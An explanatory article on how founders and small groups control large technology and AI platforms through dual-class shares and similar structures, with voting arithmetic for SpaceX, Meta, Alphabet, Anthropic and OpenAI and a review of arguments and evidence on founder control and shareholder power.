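# Private control of large technology platforms: who sets the rules when a few owners hold decisive votes

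## Who holds the votes, and which rules the votes decide

Private control of a technology platform means that one person or a small group holds enough votes in the company behind it to choose the company's directors. A platform here is any service that hosts, ranks or generates information for a mass public, such as a social network (Instagram, X), a search engine (Google) or an AI assistant (ChatGPT). Many of the largest platforms are controlled this way. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns X and the AI assistant Grok. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the assistants Claude and ChatGPT, have more unusual arrangements, in which a trust or a nonprofit foundation picks most or all of the directors.

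People disagree about whether private control of platforms needs a remedy. Some would leave founders in charge. Others would give the remaining shareholders more power, bind companies from within through trusts and oversight boards, regulate platforms as utilities or as media owners, put legal duties on the owner, whoever that is, or make it easier for users to leave. Much of the disagreement depends on whether owners really change what people see and think, and whether governments would do worse with the same power. The first question, though, is how owners hold control, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic and company law.

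### Votes and money

A share of stock carries voting rights, which let its owner vote on directors and major corporate decisions, and cash-flow rights, which are a claim on the company's profits and sale value. In the simplest companies, every share has one vote, so someone with 10% of the shares has 10% of both rights. Dual-class shares separate these rights. Typically the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, the founders keep Class B shares with ten votes each, and both classes receive the same dividends.

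Suppose a founder holds a fraction *f* of all the shares, all of them ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder casts 10*f* votes and the others cast 1 − *f*, so the founder's portion of the total is

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*).

A founder who holds a fraction *f* of the equity in ten-vote shares, while everyone else holds one-vote shares, has a majority of the votes once 10*f* exceeds 1 − *f*. This happens at one eleventh, or about 9.1% of the equity. A founder with 5% of the company has about 34% of the votes, and one with 20% has about 71%. The threshold depends only on the number of votes per share, so with twenty votes it would fall to one twenty-first, under 5%.

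Meta fits the formula almost exactly. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of its Class B stock, which gives him 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the company, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal posted by the investor network PRI. The formula gives 61% of the votes for a 13.5% stake.

Alphabet has added a third class, Class C, with no votes. Class C makes up 45% of the company's shares, which lowers the equity needed for a majority of votes from 9.1% to 5%, because the founders only have to outvote the Class A holders. On 6 April 2026, the date Alphabet (2026) set for deciding who could vote at its annual meeting, Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. Those figures imply that their voting shares are only about 6% of Alphabet's stock, though any Class C shares they own would add to that. Alphabet sold more stock in June, with little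 effect on the votes. Class B still has 58.83% of them after the sale, according to the offering document that Stifel (2026), a brokerage, published.

### SpaceX, X and xAI

Musk's holding is the largest of these and the most complicated. He bought the social network Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X. On 28 March 2025 his AI company xAI, the developer of Grok, acquired X. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes both deals as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026. Its shareholders now own part of a launch business, a satellite internet provider, a social network and an AI developer, and cannot vote on any of them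 separately.

Before the offering, Musk held 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, which together gave him 85.1% of the votes. Selling new Class A shares to the public was to reduce that to 84.4%, or 82.4% excluding stock options he had not yet exercised.

Musk's share of SpaceX's equity is less clear. The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put it at about 42%, and other press reports have given similar figures. The holdings in the prospectus add up to 49.8% before the offering. The gap probably comes from 350 million options and 1.3 billion restricted shares, which become fully his only if he and the company meet certain conditions. Without both, his stake is 42.4%. After the listing, Musk disclosed a stake of 48.4% as of 30 June, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc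 stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). That stake is 6.42 billion shares, which matches the prospectus total including the restricted shares and options.

Musk can already vote his restricted shares, although they have not vested. SpaceX's board granted him a billion of them in January 2026, and they carry ten billion votes, more than 15% of the total. They vest in portions, each of which requires the company to reach a set market value and establish a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants.

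Very little that SpaceX does in the ordinary course of business will loosen Musk's control. Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, become one-vote Class A shares when their holder sells them, with exceptions for family, trusts and the like, and SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain permitted entities. When other insiders sell, Musk therefore holds a larger share of the remaining Class B stock. Acquisitions also reduce his voting power very little. SpaceX paid for Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, with $60 billion of its own stock, and *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, calculates that the deal reduced his share of the votes by less than one percentage point. SpaceX's charter authorises about 36 billion Class A shares, of which some 7.4 billion were to exist after the offering. If the company issued all the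 rest to other people and Musk sold nothing, his share of the equity would fall to about 15%, but he would still have 57% of the votes.

The charter also lets Class B holders, voting alone, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. Musk could still choose those five if he lost his majority of the overall vote, as long as he held most of the Class B shares. Only a majority of Class B can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported a letter in which a group of fund overseers wrote that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself.

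### Controlled companies

Nasdaq defines a controlled company as one in which a single person, or a group acting together, has more than half the votes for directors. Unlike other listed firms, a controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, fully independent committees to choose directors and set executive pay, or yearly evaluations of those committees. SpaceX intends to use some of these exemptions.

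The fund overseers complained that the status lets Musk do without a majority-independent board. It does, although SpaceX's board classes five of its eight directors as independent. That label may not be very reassuring. One of the five, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on the board of Tesla, the car company Musk runs, and another, Steve Jurvetson, sat there for eleven years. A third, Donald Harrison, is an executive at Google, a direct competitor in AI assistants. The exemption matters more for the committee that handles pay and nominations, where one of the three seats is to go to Antonio Gracias, whom the board does not class as independent.

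Neither Page nor Brin alone holds a majority of Alphabet's votes, so the company would meet the test only if the two counted as a group acting together.

Anthropic, which filed to list in October 2026, also describes itself as a controlled company, but its founders' control rests on a different share structure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company will issue a single Class F share to an entity owned by its seven co-founders. This share will always have 50.1% of the votes on general matters and has no economic rights. The threshold of one-eleventh of the equity therefore does not apply, since the founders could sell all their other stock without reducing that 50.1%. They need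 an arrangement like this because their stakes are small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, which cites a person close to Anthropic who spoke to The Information. However, a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors.

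When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the equity in the business and the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. OpenAI has no founder who holds extra votes through dual-class shares.

| Company | Main platforms | Who chooses the board | Votes | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | X, Grok | Elon Musk | About 82%; over 85% with options (June 2026) | 48.4% with options and restricted shares |
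| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Meta AI | Mark Zuckerberg | 61% (2026) | Roughly 13% |
| Alphabet | Google Search, YouTube, Gemini | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | 27.4% and 25.3% (April 2026) | About 6% together, leaving out Class C |
| Anthropic | Claude | A trust elects the majority; the seven founders decide the rest | Founders: 50.1% on general matters, once listed | None attached to those votes; the chief executive owns about 2% |
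| OpenAI | ChatGPT | OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Right to appoint and remove directors | About 26% (October 2025) |

### From votes to platform rules

Shareholders elect directors by vote. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, and of Texas, where SpaceX is, the board of directors is in charge of the company's business. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the people who write the rules, either directly or through other managers.

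This section covers four kinds of platform rules. A company decides which posts, advertisements and accounts its service permits. It decides how to rank what remains, which a social network does with a feed algorithm, software that chooses and orders the posts a user sees. It decides how its AI should answer, partly through training and partly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It also decides which products to release and with what limits, such as whether to launch an image generator and whether it will draw real people.

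The four can overlap. SpaceX reports that Grok improves personalisation and recommendations on X, and it gives Grok a prominent place in the X app. A decision about how to build Grok may therefore also affect what appears in people's feeds.

Shareholders vote on almost none of the rules that govern these platforms. Meta's shareholders considered twelve proposals at their annual meeting in May 2026. They voted on directors, the auditor and a series of shareholder proposals, including one on oversight of the data Meta uses for AI and one on human rights (Quartr, *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary*, 2026). Alphabet's ballot came a little closer to platform rules, with shareholder proposals on "politicized content moderation" and AI-generated misinformation (Quartr, *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary*, 2026). But such proposals are normally advisory, and none of these would put a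 particular ranking change or system prompt to a vote.

They also stand little chance if the controller objects. Meta (2026) reported that holders of about 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were present or represented at its meeting. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they had 66% of the votes represented. That was more than Zuckerberg's nominal 61% because the absentees were mostly Class A holders. If every Class A holder present had backed a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed, it would have lost by about two to one.

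Votes affect the rules indirectly, through the power to replace whoever makes them, and the number of steps this takes varies a good deal. At Alphabet, the founders sit on the board while Sundar Pichai runs the company. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, directors need a majority of the voting power present to be elected. As shareholders, Page and Brin could not order anyone to reverse a change to Google's search ranking, but they could persuade the board, or together replace its members until it appointed a chief executive who would reverse it. Directors are supposed to resist some of this pressure, because they owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully, to the company and all its shareholders. A director who simply follows one shareholder's orders may be breaching that duty. Still, directors have a reason to listen to shareholders who can end their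 appointments.

Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX are each controlling shareholder, chairman and chief executive. As chief executives, they can order a change to a feed algorithm, and their votes prevent anyone else from overruling or dismissing them. Whether Musk has in fact tilted X or Grok is a separate question of evidence. A chief executive without a controlling stake can also rewrite the rules overnight, but has to keep the confidence of a board that others elect.

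Anthropic falls between these cases. Its chief executive is one of the founders behind the 50.1% share, but the trust picks most of the directors he answers to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the founders' position is stronger than the board's makeup suggests.

Staff lower in the company also have some discretion. Engineers adjust ranking systems constantly, and neither directors nor a chief executive could review every adjustment. Much of what a platform does to its users therefore results from ordinary staff decisions that no controller has considered, made within targets set by people higher up.

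### Accountable to whom

Critics of these arrangements usually say that controllers lack accountability. Accountability means having to give reasons to someone who can impose consequences. A company that explains its ranking system to people who can do nothing about it is open but not accountable. A user who quits imposes a small consequence, but that isn't accountability either if the company never has to give the user a reason. The claim also means little unless critics say to whom the controllers should be accountable, and for platforms there are at least four candidates.

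Companies explain themselves most to investors, because securities law requires listed companies to publish the filings that supply nearly every number above. But investors have less power to impose consequences at a controlled company than elsewhere, because they can sell their shares but cannot win a vote. Meta does not report how each share class voted, so the shareholder proposal on PRI's site asks it to. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that supported the request, argued that Class A and Class B holders appear to want different things. Fortune reported that SpaceX shareholders must take their claims to arbitration, which also limits their access to the courts.

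Regulators and courts have nonetheless acted against Musk before. In 2018 he settled a case over his Twitter posts about taking Tesla private, paying a $20 million penalty and giving up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years. In March 2026 a jury found for former Twitter investors over two statements he made in 2022 while he was buying the company, a verdict he was still contesting when SpaceX filed its prospectus. Both cases concerned what he told investors about a deal, not the rules on what users may say or see. Giving shareholders more power would make a controller answerable to people with a financial interest in the outcome, who may want things that are bad for users, such as a feed that holds people's attention at the expense of their sleep.

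The rules affect users directly, but users have almost no formal say in them. They can complain, appeal a decision if the company allows it, or leave. Leaving hurts the company only if enough users have somewhere else to go.

Platforms can affect people who do not use them. A false accusation may spread on a network where its target has no account, or an AI assistant may give strangers a wrong answer about someone. Voters live with the results of elections in which their neighbours got the news from a feed. Non-users cannot respond by leaving the platform. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct materially affects, who can include non-users. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

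That leaves the public, acting through legislatures, regulators and courts. These can compel a company to explain itself, fine it, break it up or forbid a practice, so the public is the only group able to impose serious consequences on a controller with 85% of the votes. Government can also apply pressure without using platform law. SpaceX sells launches, satellite services and AI products to the US government, which can end those contracts at its convenience and without advance notice. Since the mergers, SpaceX also sets the rules on X, so an official who disliked those rules could threaten its business without having to justify anything in court.

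## The case for leaving control with founders

Almost nobody inside SpaceX or Meta can overrule the founder, and defenders of founder control see this as much of its value. They argue that founders sometimes know things about their companies that they cannot yet prove, and that shareholders with the power to dismiss them would often do so before they could prove it. Investors accepted the terms when they bought the shares, and a visible owner gives the public someone to blame. Some economists also argue that separating voting rights from rights to profits can make a controller easier to replace.

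These arguments are mostly about what is good for investors. Defenders of founder control rarely discuss whether the same arguments hold for the people who use a platform.

### What the founder sees

Holding a controlling stake is expensive because it ties up the founder's wealth in one company, and selling the stake means giving up control. A founder who only wanted a good return could spread the money across many investments and run the company for a salary. The usual explanation for keeping control is that it lets founders take more than their share, for instance through inflated pay or deals with their other businesses. Goshen and Hamdani offer a more favorable explanation in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, a 2016 law review article. They argue that founders value control because it protects their "idiosyncratic vision", meaning a founder's belief that a certain way of running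 the business will earn above-market returns, including the parts of that belief that outsiders cannot observe or check. If the founder is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

Control matters because business plans take time. When a product is late, investors cannot easily tell whether the founder is incompetent, unlucky or close to finishing. Even with the same information, they may disagree with the founder. Investors with the power to stop projects will sometimes stop good ones.

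Henry Ford is the main example. Investors controlled his first firm, the Detroit Automobile Company, and wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. The investors eventually shut the firm down. The same dispute at his second firm, the Henry Ford Company, ended with the investors replacing him with Henry Leland. Ford kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the great successes of business history. However, the second company also did well after Leland renamed it Cadillac and produced the car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge this, and use the example only to show how much founders value control, not to claim that founders are always right.

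Pressure can also come from the stock market. If investors undervalue projects that take ten years to pay off, a listed company's share price will suffer while it pursues one. Goshen and Hamdani think this happens but admit that researchers dispute it. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026) point to Michael Dell, Warren Buffett and the founders of Alphabet as revered business builders whose companies have dual-class shares. That list doesn't prove much, since it includes only successful founders. In their survey *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, the finance professors Adams and Ferreira (2026) point out that any arrangement that protects the visionaries who are right will also protect the ones who are wrong.

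As an answer to this problem, Goshen and Hamdani prefer a controller who owns most of the equity as well as most of the votes over dual-class shares, because such a person bears most of the losses from their own mistakes. Zuckerberg bears about 13 cents of every dollar Meta loses and Musk more than 40 cents of every dollar SpaceX loses, so the theory fits SpaceX better than Meta.

They also set aside some motives that matter a great deal for platforms. In their account, vision is about returns that all shareholders receive, while fame and political power benefit only the founder. For the purposes of the argument, they assume that nobody values control in itself. Their theory therefore does not cover a founder who keeps a social network for the influence it brings, even if that founder also has brilliant ideas about the product.

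### Consent and blame

Another argument is that shareholders consent to founder control. Nobody has to buy shares with weak votes, and the companies say clearly that the votes are weak. Anthropic told prospective buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, Lichtenberg reported. US exchange rules support this argument. Since 1994 a company has been able to list with several classes of stock, but a listed company may not reduce the votes of its existing shareholders.

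Law professor John Coffee argues that if founders accepted a lower price for their stock in order to keep control, it would be unfair for other shareholders to take that control away without paying for it. A post on Columbia Law School's blog endorses this argument. It depends on founders having accepted a lower price, and the studies that Adams and Ferreira review disagree on whether they did. Dual-class companies that listed in the 1990s sold at lower prices, relative to their earnings, than single-class ones. But Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class companies, and found that the dual-class ones started out with valuations about 14% higher relative to their assets, so their founders kept control and still got a good price.

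A ban on unequal votes may also lead founders who want to keep control to raise less money from the public or keep their companies private. Musk held X privately from 2022 until SpaceX listed in 2026, and during those years X did not have to make the public filings required of listed companies.

Still, consent covers only the people who gave it. An investor who dislikes Meta's terms can buy other shares, but a parent whose child's school sends its notices through WhatsApp has not agreed to anything about who controls Meta.

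On blame, Sonnenfeld and Tian draw on Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's classic 1932 critique of the modern corporation. They read Berle and Means as fearing companies with millions of scattered shareholders, where a hired executive who owned no stock could do as he pleased. A company with a dominant owner avoids that problem. The argument can be extended to platforms. When X changes a rule, everyone knows whom to criticise, whereas at a company with no controlling owner the chief executive can blame the board and the board can blame its advisers.

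Having an identifiable owner helps somewhat, because regulators and journalists find it easier to pursue a person than a committee. But knowing who the owner is does not give users or minority shareholders any new way to impose consequences.

### How separating votes from profits could ease a change of control

The obvious objection to founder control is that nobody can remove a founder who holds most of the votes and turns out to be wrong. *Unbundling Ownership and Control* (Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, 2013; journal version 2015) argues that separating votes from profits can, under some conditions, help control pass to a better person. Daniel Ferreira also co-wrote the 2026 survey, which is favorable to the model.

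The model has two shareholders, an insider who runs the company and an outsider who might run it better. Profit depends on luck and the ability of whoever is in charge. Each shareholder knows their own ability but not the other's, and both care only about money.

Suppose the profit a person would earn for the company is equally likely to be any figure from $0 to $100 million. The insider owns 60% of the shares and the outsider 40%. The insider would earn the company $55 million and the outsider $80 million, so a change of control would add $25 million.

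Suppose first that control comes bundled with ownership, so whoever takes charge must buy out the other. The insider's 60% is worth $33 million if nothing changes. The outsider's 40% is worth $22 million, and full ownership would be worth $80 million to the outsider, so both gain from a sale at any price between $33 million and $58 million. But the outsider cannot see how much the company would really earn under the insider. The insider can claim to be about to earn $90 million and demand $54 million for the stake. The outsider knows that any insider would say that, and may offer only $45 million. If neither gives way, the insider stays in charge, even though the outsider would manage the company better.

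A cleverer procedure can make both people honest:

1. Each writes down a figure for the profit they would earn.
2. The person with the higher figure gets the whole company.
3. The loser receives cash equal to the winner's figure.

An insider worth $55 million wants to win only against figures below $55 million, and an honest bid achieves that. The loser is paid the higher of two random figures, which averages $66.7 million, and the money has to come from entry fees. The insider with the least to gain is one worth $60 million, who expects $68 million from the procedure and already has $36 million, and so would pay at most $32 million to take part. The outsider with the least to gain is one worth nothing, who expects $50 million and already has $20 million, and so would pay at most $30 million. Fees that nobody would refuse therefore raise at most $62 million, which is $4.7 million too little.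 Ferreira and colleagues' results imply that no other procedure that always picks the better manager can close this gap if the winner has to own everything.

Now suppose that control can change hands without any shares changing hands. The insider and the outsider each state their ability, and the more able one takes charge. The company earns $80 million, so the insider's 60% is worth $48 million instead of $33 million, and the outsider's 40% is worth $32 million instead of $22 million. An insider who kept the job by exaggerating would lose $15 million. Because the two have no price to negotiate, neither has a reason to hold out.

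In practice a new controller probably needs to own some shares, because someone with no stake has less reason not to divert the company's money. Let *s* be the minimum stake. Control can move alone as long as both people already own at least *s*, which in the example means any minimum up to 40%. Otherwise some shares must change hands, and an efficient handover becomes harder the more the insider owns. In the evenly spread case, the most the insider can own before it becomes impossible is

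(1 + √(1 − 4*s*/3)) / 2.

This is about 93% with a 20% minimum and about 79% with a 50% minimum. The departing insider should also keep as many shares as the minimum allows, as a kind of severance payment in stock.

It is unclear how far this applies to the big platforms. Ferreira and colleagues had closely held companies in mind, where a few large shareholders can negotiate, and they warn against using the model to predict the outcome of hostile bids. Other theorists have reached a similar result for companies with many small shareholders, although a bad bidder can also buy control cheaply if too many of the shares are non-voting.

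The assumption that the insider cares only about money seems to me-too strong for a social network.

In the example, an insider who valued being in charge at more than $15 million would exaggerate and stay. Platform owners may well value being in charge that much.

The charters also prevent trades like the one the model recommends. SpaceX's ten-vote shares lose their extra votes when sold, so Musk cannot sell those votes to an abler stranger. He could appoint someone else as chief executive and keep his shares, but he could reverse that the next day, whereas the handover in the model is binding.

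The evidence is mixed on whether unequal votes help or hinder changes of control. Adams and Ferreira cite a study of 142 US companies, mostly closely held, that introduced unequal votes between 1978 and 1998. Other firms had bought about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for comparable single-class companies. But in a more recent sample of venture-backed companies, buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class firms and 32% of the single-class ones.

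### Tenure, value and returns

For their own data, Adams and Ferreira started with 4,969 US listings from 2000 to 2025 and kept 3,290 after dropping investment funds, shell companies, very cheap stocks and some others. The share with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Technology companies were no more likely than others to list this way until about 2015, but they have been much more likely since, especially the largest.

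Adams and Ferreira found no clear sign that chief executives last longer at dual-class companies, as they should if founders used their votes to keep their jobs. Over the first ten years after listing, they estimate that the original chief executive spends 6.2 years in the job at dual-class companies and 6.5 at single-class ones. For founders, the figures are 7.25 and 7.12 years, and the margin of error on the difference runs from six months shorter to nine months longer at dual-class companies. The method can detect differences in tenure, since it shows founders lasting 1.1 years longer than other chief executives.

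One of Adams and Ferreira's comparisons points the other way. Among companies that listed by 2015, dual-class founders who had stepped down had lasted 7.5 years, compared with 6.0 for single-class founders. Adams and Ferreira call the cut-off arbitrary, and the comparison includes only 35 dual-class founders, but only the older listings have had time to produce long tenures.

For platforms, I would not lean on the tenure figures much.

 

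A founder can step down as chief executive and keep voting control. Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet, but together they have enough votes to decide who does. That kind of control cannot be measured by studying chief executives.

Adams and Ferreira judge the literature inconclusive on whether dual-class companies are worth more or less than others. Results change with the period, the type of company and the way researchers measure the gap between owners' voting power and their share of profits. Company age seems to matter. In the matched sample of Cremers and colleagues, dual-class companies had higher valuations for about six years and lower ones from the seventh.

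The numbers most favourable to founders come from Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), a set of tables covering US listings since 1980. Ritter measured returns for up to three years from the end of the first trading day, and compared each company with an established one of similar size and market value relative to book value.

| Listings, 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar stocks |
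|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Dual-class technology companies did far better than the rest, while outside technology the share structure made little difference. The tables give averages without medians or margins of error, so a few very successful companies could account for much of the 18.6-point gap. The three-year window also ends before the seventh year, when the discount appeared in the matched sample.

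Ritter counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 that listed in 2025, or 41%, compared with Adams and Ferreira's 35%. Adams and Ferreira took their dual-class labels from Ritter's database, so the difference comes from which companies they include. They leave out companies that list through an umbrella partnership, which creates a second class of shares largely for tax reasons, and this probably explains much of the gap. The figures also vary widely from year to year because so few companies list, and Ritter's was 22% in 2024.

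### What the returns leave out

Even for investors, these returns do not show the effect of unequal votes, because companies choose their own share structure. Founders of the most sought-after companies are in the best position to demand extra votes. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022, discussed by Adams and Ferreira) found that founders were more likely to keep control when private funding was plentiful and they could walk away. If strong companies give founders extra votes and also earn high returns, the returns would look good even if the votes had no effect.

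High returns may also compensate investors for risk. Investors who worry about a controller will pay less for the shares, and then earn more if nothing goes wrong. A 2023 study of large US companies found that holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled firms earned about 2.5 points a year more than shareholders in single-class firms without family control, and interpreted the difference as compensation for this risk.

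The closest thing to an experiment is the Belgian parliament's abolition of dual-class shares in 1934. Shares in companies that had used the structure since their founding fell slightly on the news, while shares in companies that had adopted it later rose. This mildly supports letting founders list with unequal votes from the start, although Adams and Ferreira have doubts about the study's statistics.

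None of this research measures what happens to users. Shill (2023) observes in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* that the literature debates whether the structure is best for investors and has neglected its costs to everyone else. Shareholder returns reflect harm to the public only when it affects the company's revenue. If a platform's owner changed how it ranks political posts and advertisers stayed, the change could affect millions of readers without moving the share price.

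The samples also consist mostly of companies that have nothing to do with public debate. Adams and Ferreira's list of dual-class companies with long-serving founders includes Dick's Sporting Goods and Under Armour alongside Meta. A founder's mistaken vision for a sportswear company costs its investors money, but customers can buy from a competitor.

Defenders could argue that a founder with secure control is also better for users, because nobody can force the founder to squeeze them for the next quarter's profit. That may sometimes be true, but the same votes would equally protect a founder who squeezed users or used the platform to promote a cause. Owners may also have a free-speech right to run a platform as they like, but that right would not depend on whether founders run companies well. Adams and Ferreira end their survey by asking whether founders' power will "spill beyond the boundaries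 of their roles and the firm", and leave the question to future research.

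## The case for giving other shareholders more power

Investors other than the controller own most of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, yet they cannot dismiss the person in charge or block most of that person's decisions. Many investors and academics want to give them those powers, either by equalising votes or by letting them veto or challenge a controller's decisions. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University have argued for this since 2017. They argue mainly that a controller who owns little of a company can make costly decisions and leave other people to pay for them.

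### Who pays for a bad decision

Agency costs are what owners lose when somebody else makes decisions with their money. Suppose a decision gives the controller a private benefit, meaning a gain the other shareholders do not share, such as inflated pay. The same decision lowers the value of the company. If the private benefit is *B*, the company's loss is *L* and the controller owns a fraction *a* of the equity, the controller bears only *aL* of the loss. The controller therefore comes out ahead whenever

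*B* > *aL*, which is the same as *L* < *B*/*a*.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) use this formula in *Controllers Unbound* to show how large a company loss a controller would tolerate. If a decision brings the controller a private benefit of $100 million, a controller with 40% of the equity gains as long as the decision costs the company less than $250 million. With 5% of the equity, the limit is $2 billion.

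Suppose a decision would cost the company $1 billion but earn its controlling owner $100 million personally. An owner with 40% of the shares would lose $400 million on them, and so would refuse. One with 5% would lose only $50 million, and so would go ahead, leaving the other shareholders with a loss of $950 million.

The limit rises faster as the stake shrinks. Cutting the stake from 50% to 40% raises the limit by $50 million, while cutting it from 10% to 5% raises it by $1 billion. For this reason, in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) focused on controllers with a small minority of the equity and looked for ways to make them keep a minimum stake. Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta, so his limit is about $740 million. Musk has about 42% of SpaceX's cash-flow rights, according to Adams and Ferreira, so his limit is about $238 million.

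The formula also explains why controllers keep unequal votes after the reasons for them have faded. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argued that the advantages of a founder's leadership tend to shrink after a company lists, while the costs grow. If equal votes would make the company worth $1 billion more, a controller with 5% would gain $50 million from the change, and would refuse it if control was worth more to them than that. The discount that Cremers and colleagues found from the seventh year after listing fits this account, although the overall evidence on how dual-class stock affects company value is inconclusive.

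Controllers may resist this temptation. At Meta's market value of about $1.5 trillion, Zuckerberg's stake is worth roughly $200 billion, and someone that rich might not bother with an extra $100 million. But someone that rich can also afford to spend heavily on other things. If a platform's owner valued political influence at $100 million, the same formula would apply, and the private benefit would never appear in the company's accounts. Bebchuk and Kastiel think reputation is a weak restraint, especially on controlled companies that get little press. Meta and X get a lot of press, so reputation may restrain their owners somewhat more.

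### Equal votes

The simplest remedy is one vote per share. Under that rule, Zuckerberg's share of the vote at Meta would fall from 61% to about 13.5%. He would still be the largest voter by a wide margin, but the other shareholders could outvote him.

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted in 2026 on whether to give other shareholders more power. In PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, the sponsors of the Meta proposal asked the board to work towards one vote per share within seven years, or another period it could justify. The proposal failed, with 26.5% of the votes cast in favour. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 1,312,681,056 votes for it and 3,647,675,248 against.

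Zuckerberg had 3,418,879,127 votes, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Subtracting them from the votes against leaves 228,796,121. Independent support was therefore

1,312,681,056 / (1,312,681,056 + 228,796,121) = 85.2%.

This assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal. The vote totals nearly prove this, because he holds more than twice as many votes as the proposal received and very few shareholders abstained.

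At Alphabet, about 3.847 billion votes were cast for equal voting and 8.503 billion against. Page and Brin held 7.480 billion votes between them, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). If both founders voted against, the other shareholders cast only 1.023 billion votes against, and 79.0% of their votes were in favour, compared with 31% overall. The totals don't rule out a yes vote from Brin, whose 3.6 billion votes would fit within the 3.8 billion in favour, but one is very unlikely because he sits on the board that opposed the proposal.

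In *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor removed every Class B vote, including those of other directors and early investors, and found about 96% support for equal voting among the rest. The same method suggests that most independent votes went against Alphabet's executive pay, but removing only Page's and Brin's votes leaves about 52% in favour. Support for equal voting is large under both methods, while the pay result depends on who counts as independent.

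Investors who want equal votes do not necessarily want new management. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post by corpgov that subtracts Zuckerberg's votes from the totals for every ballot item, puts support for his re-election as a director at 79.4% of the remaining votes. Most independent holders seem to want the power to remove him but not to use it now. They did oppose one director, John Elkann, who had missed more than a quarter of his meetings. He received only 44.6% of the independent votes, but Zuckerberg's votes re-elected him.

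A majority of Meta's independent shareholders have asked for equal votes, but Zuckerberg would have to agree. A Delaware company cannot take votes away from a class of shares unless holders of that class approve, and he owns 99.8% of Meta's Class B stock.

### Shareholder proposals

Both votes took place under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The rule lets a shareholder with a fairly small holding put a proposal on the company's ballot at the company's expense. Investors can express a view this way at little cost, and the results are public.

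A controlled company can ignore advisory shareholder votes year after year. Meta has done so with the proposal for equal voting rights, which had 84% support from outside shareholders in 2024, according to its sponsors. At a company without a controlling shareholder, directors who ignored a majority like that would risk losing their seats.

A shareholder proposal can still have some effect before anyone votes. A church pension plan asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, saying in part that it had set up a new Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. It is unclear whether shareholder pressure led to that committee.

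The SEC may rescind the rule itself. In September 2026 it issued a statement on its proposal to do so, and said that shareholders would still be able to make proposals, as Timothy Doyle and Robert Eccles reported on Columbia Law School's blog. If the rule were rescinded, state law and company bylaws would matter more. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already lets listed companies accept proposals only from holders of at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, who must also solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Musk has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, so if the company adopted the Texas requirements, nobody could make a proposal without first soliciting him.

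### Sunset clauses, stock exchanges and indexes

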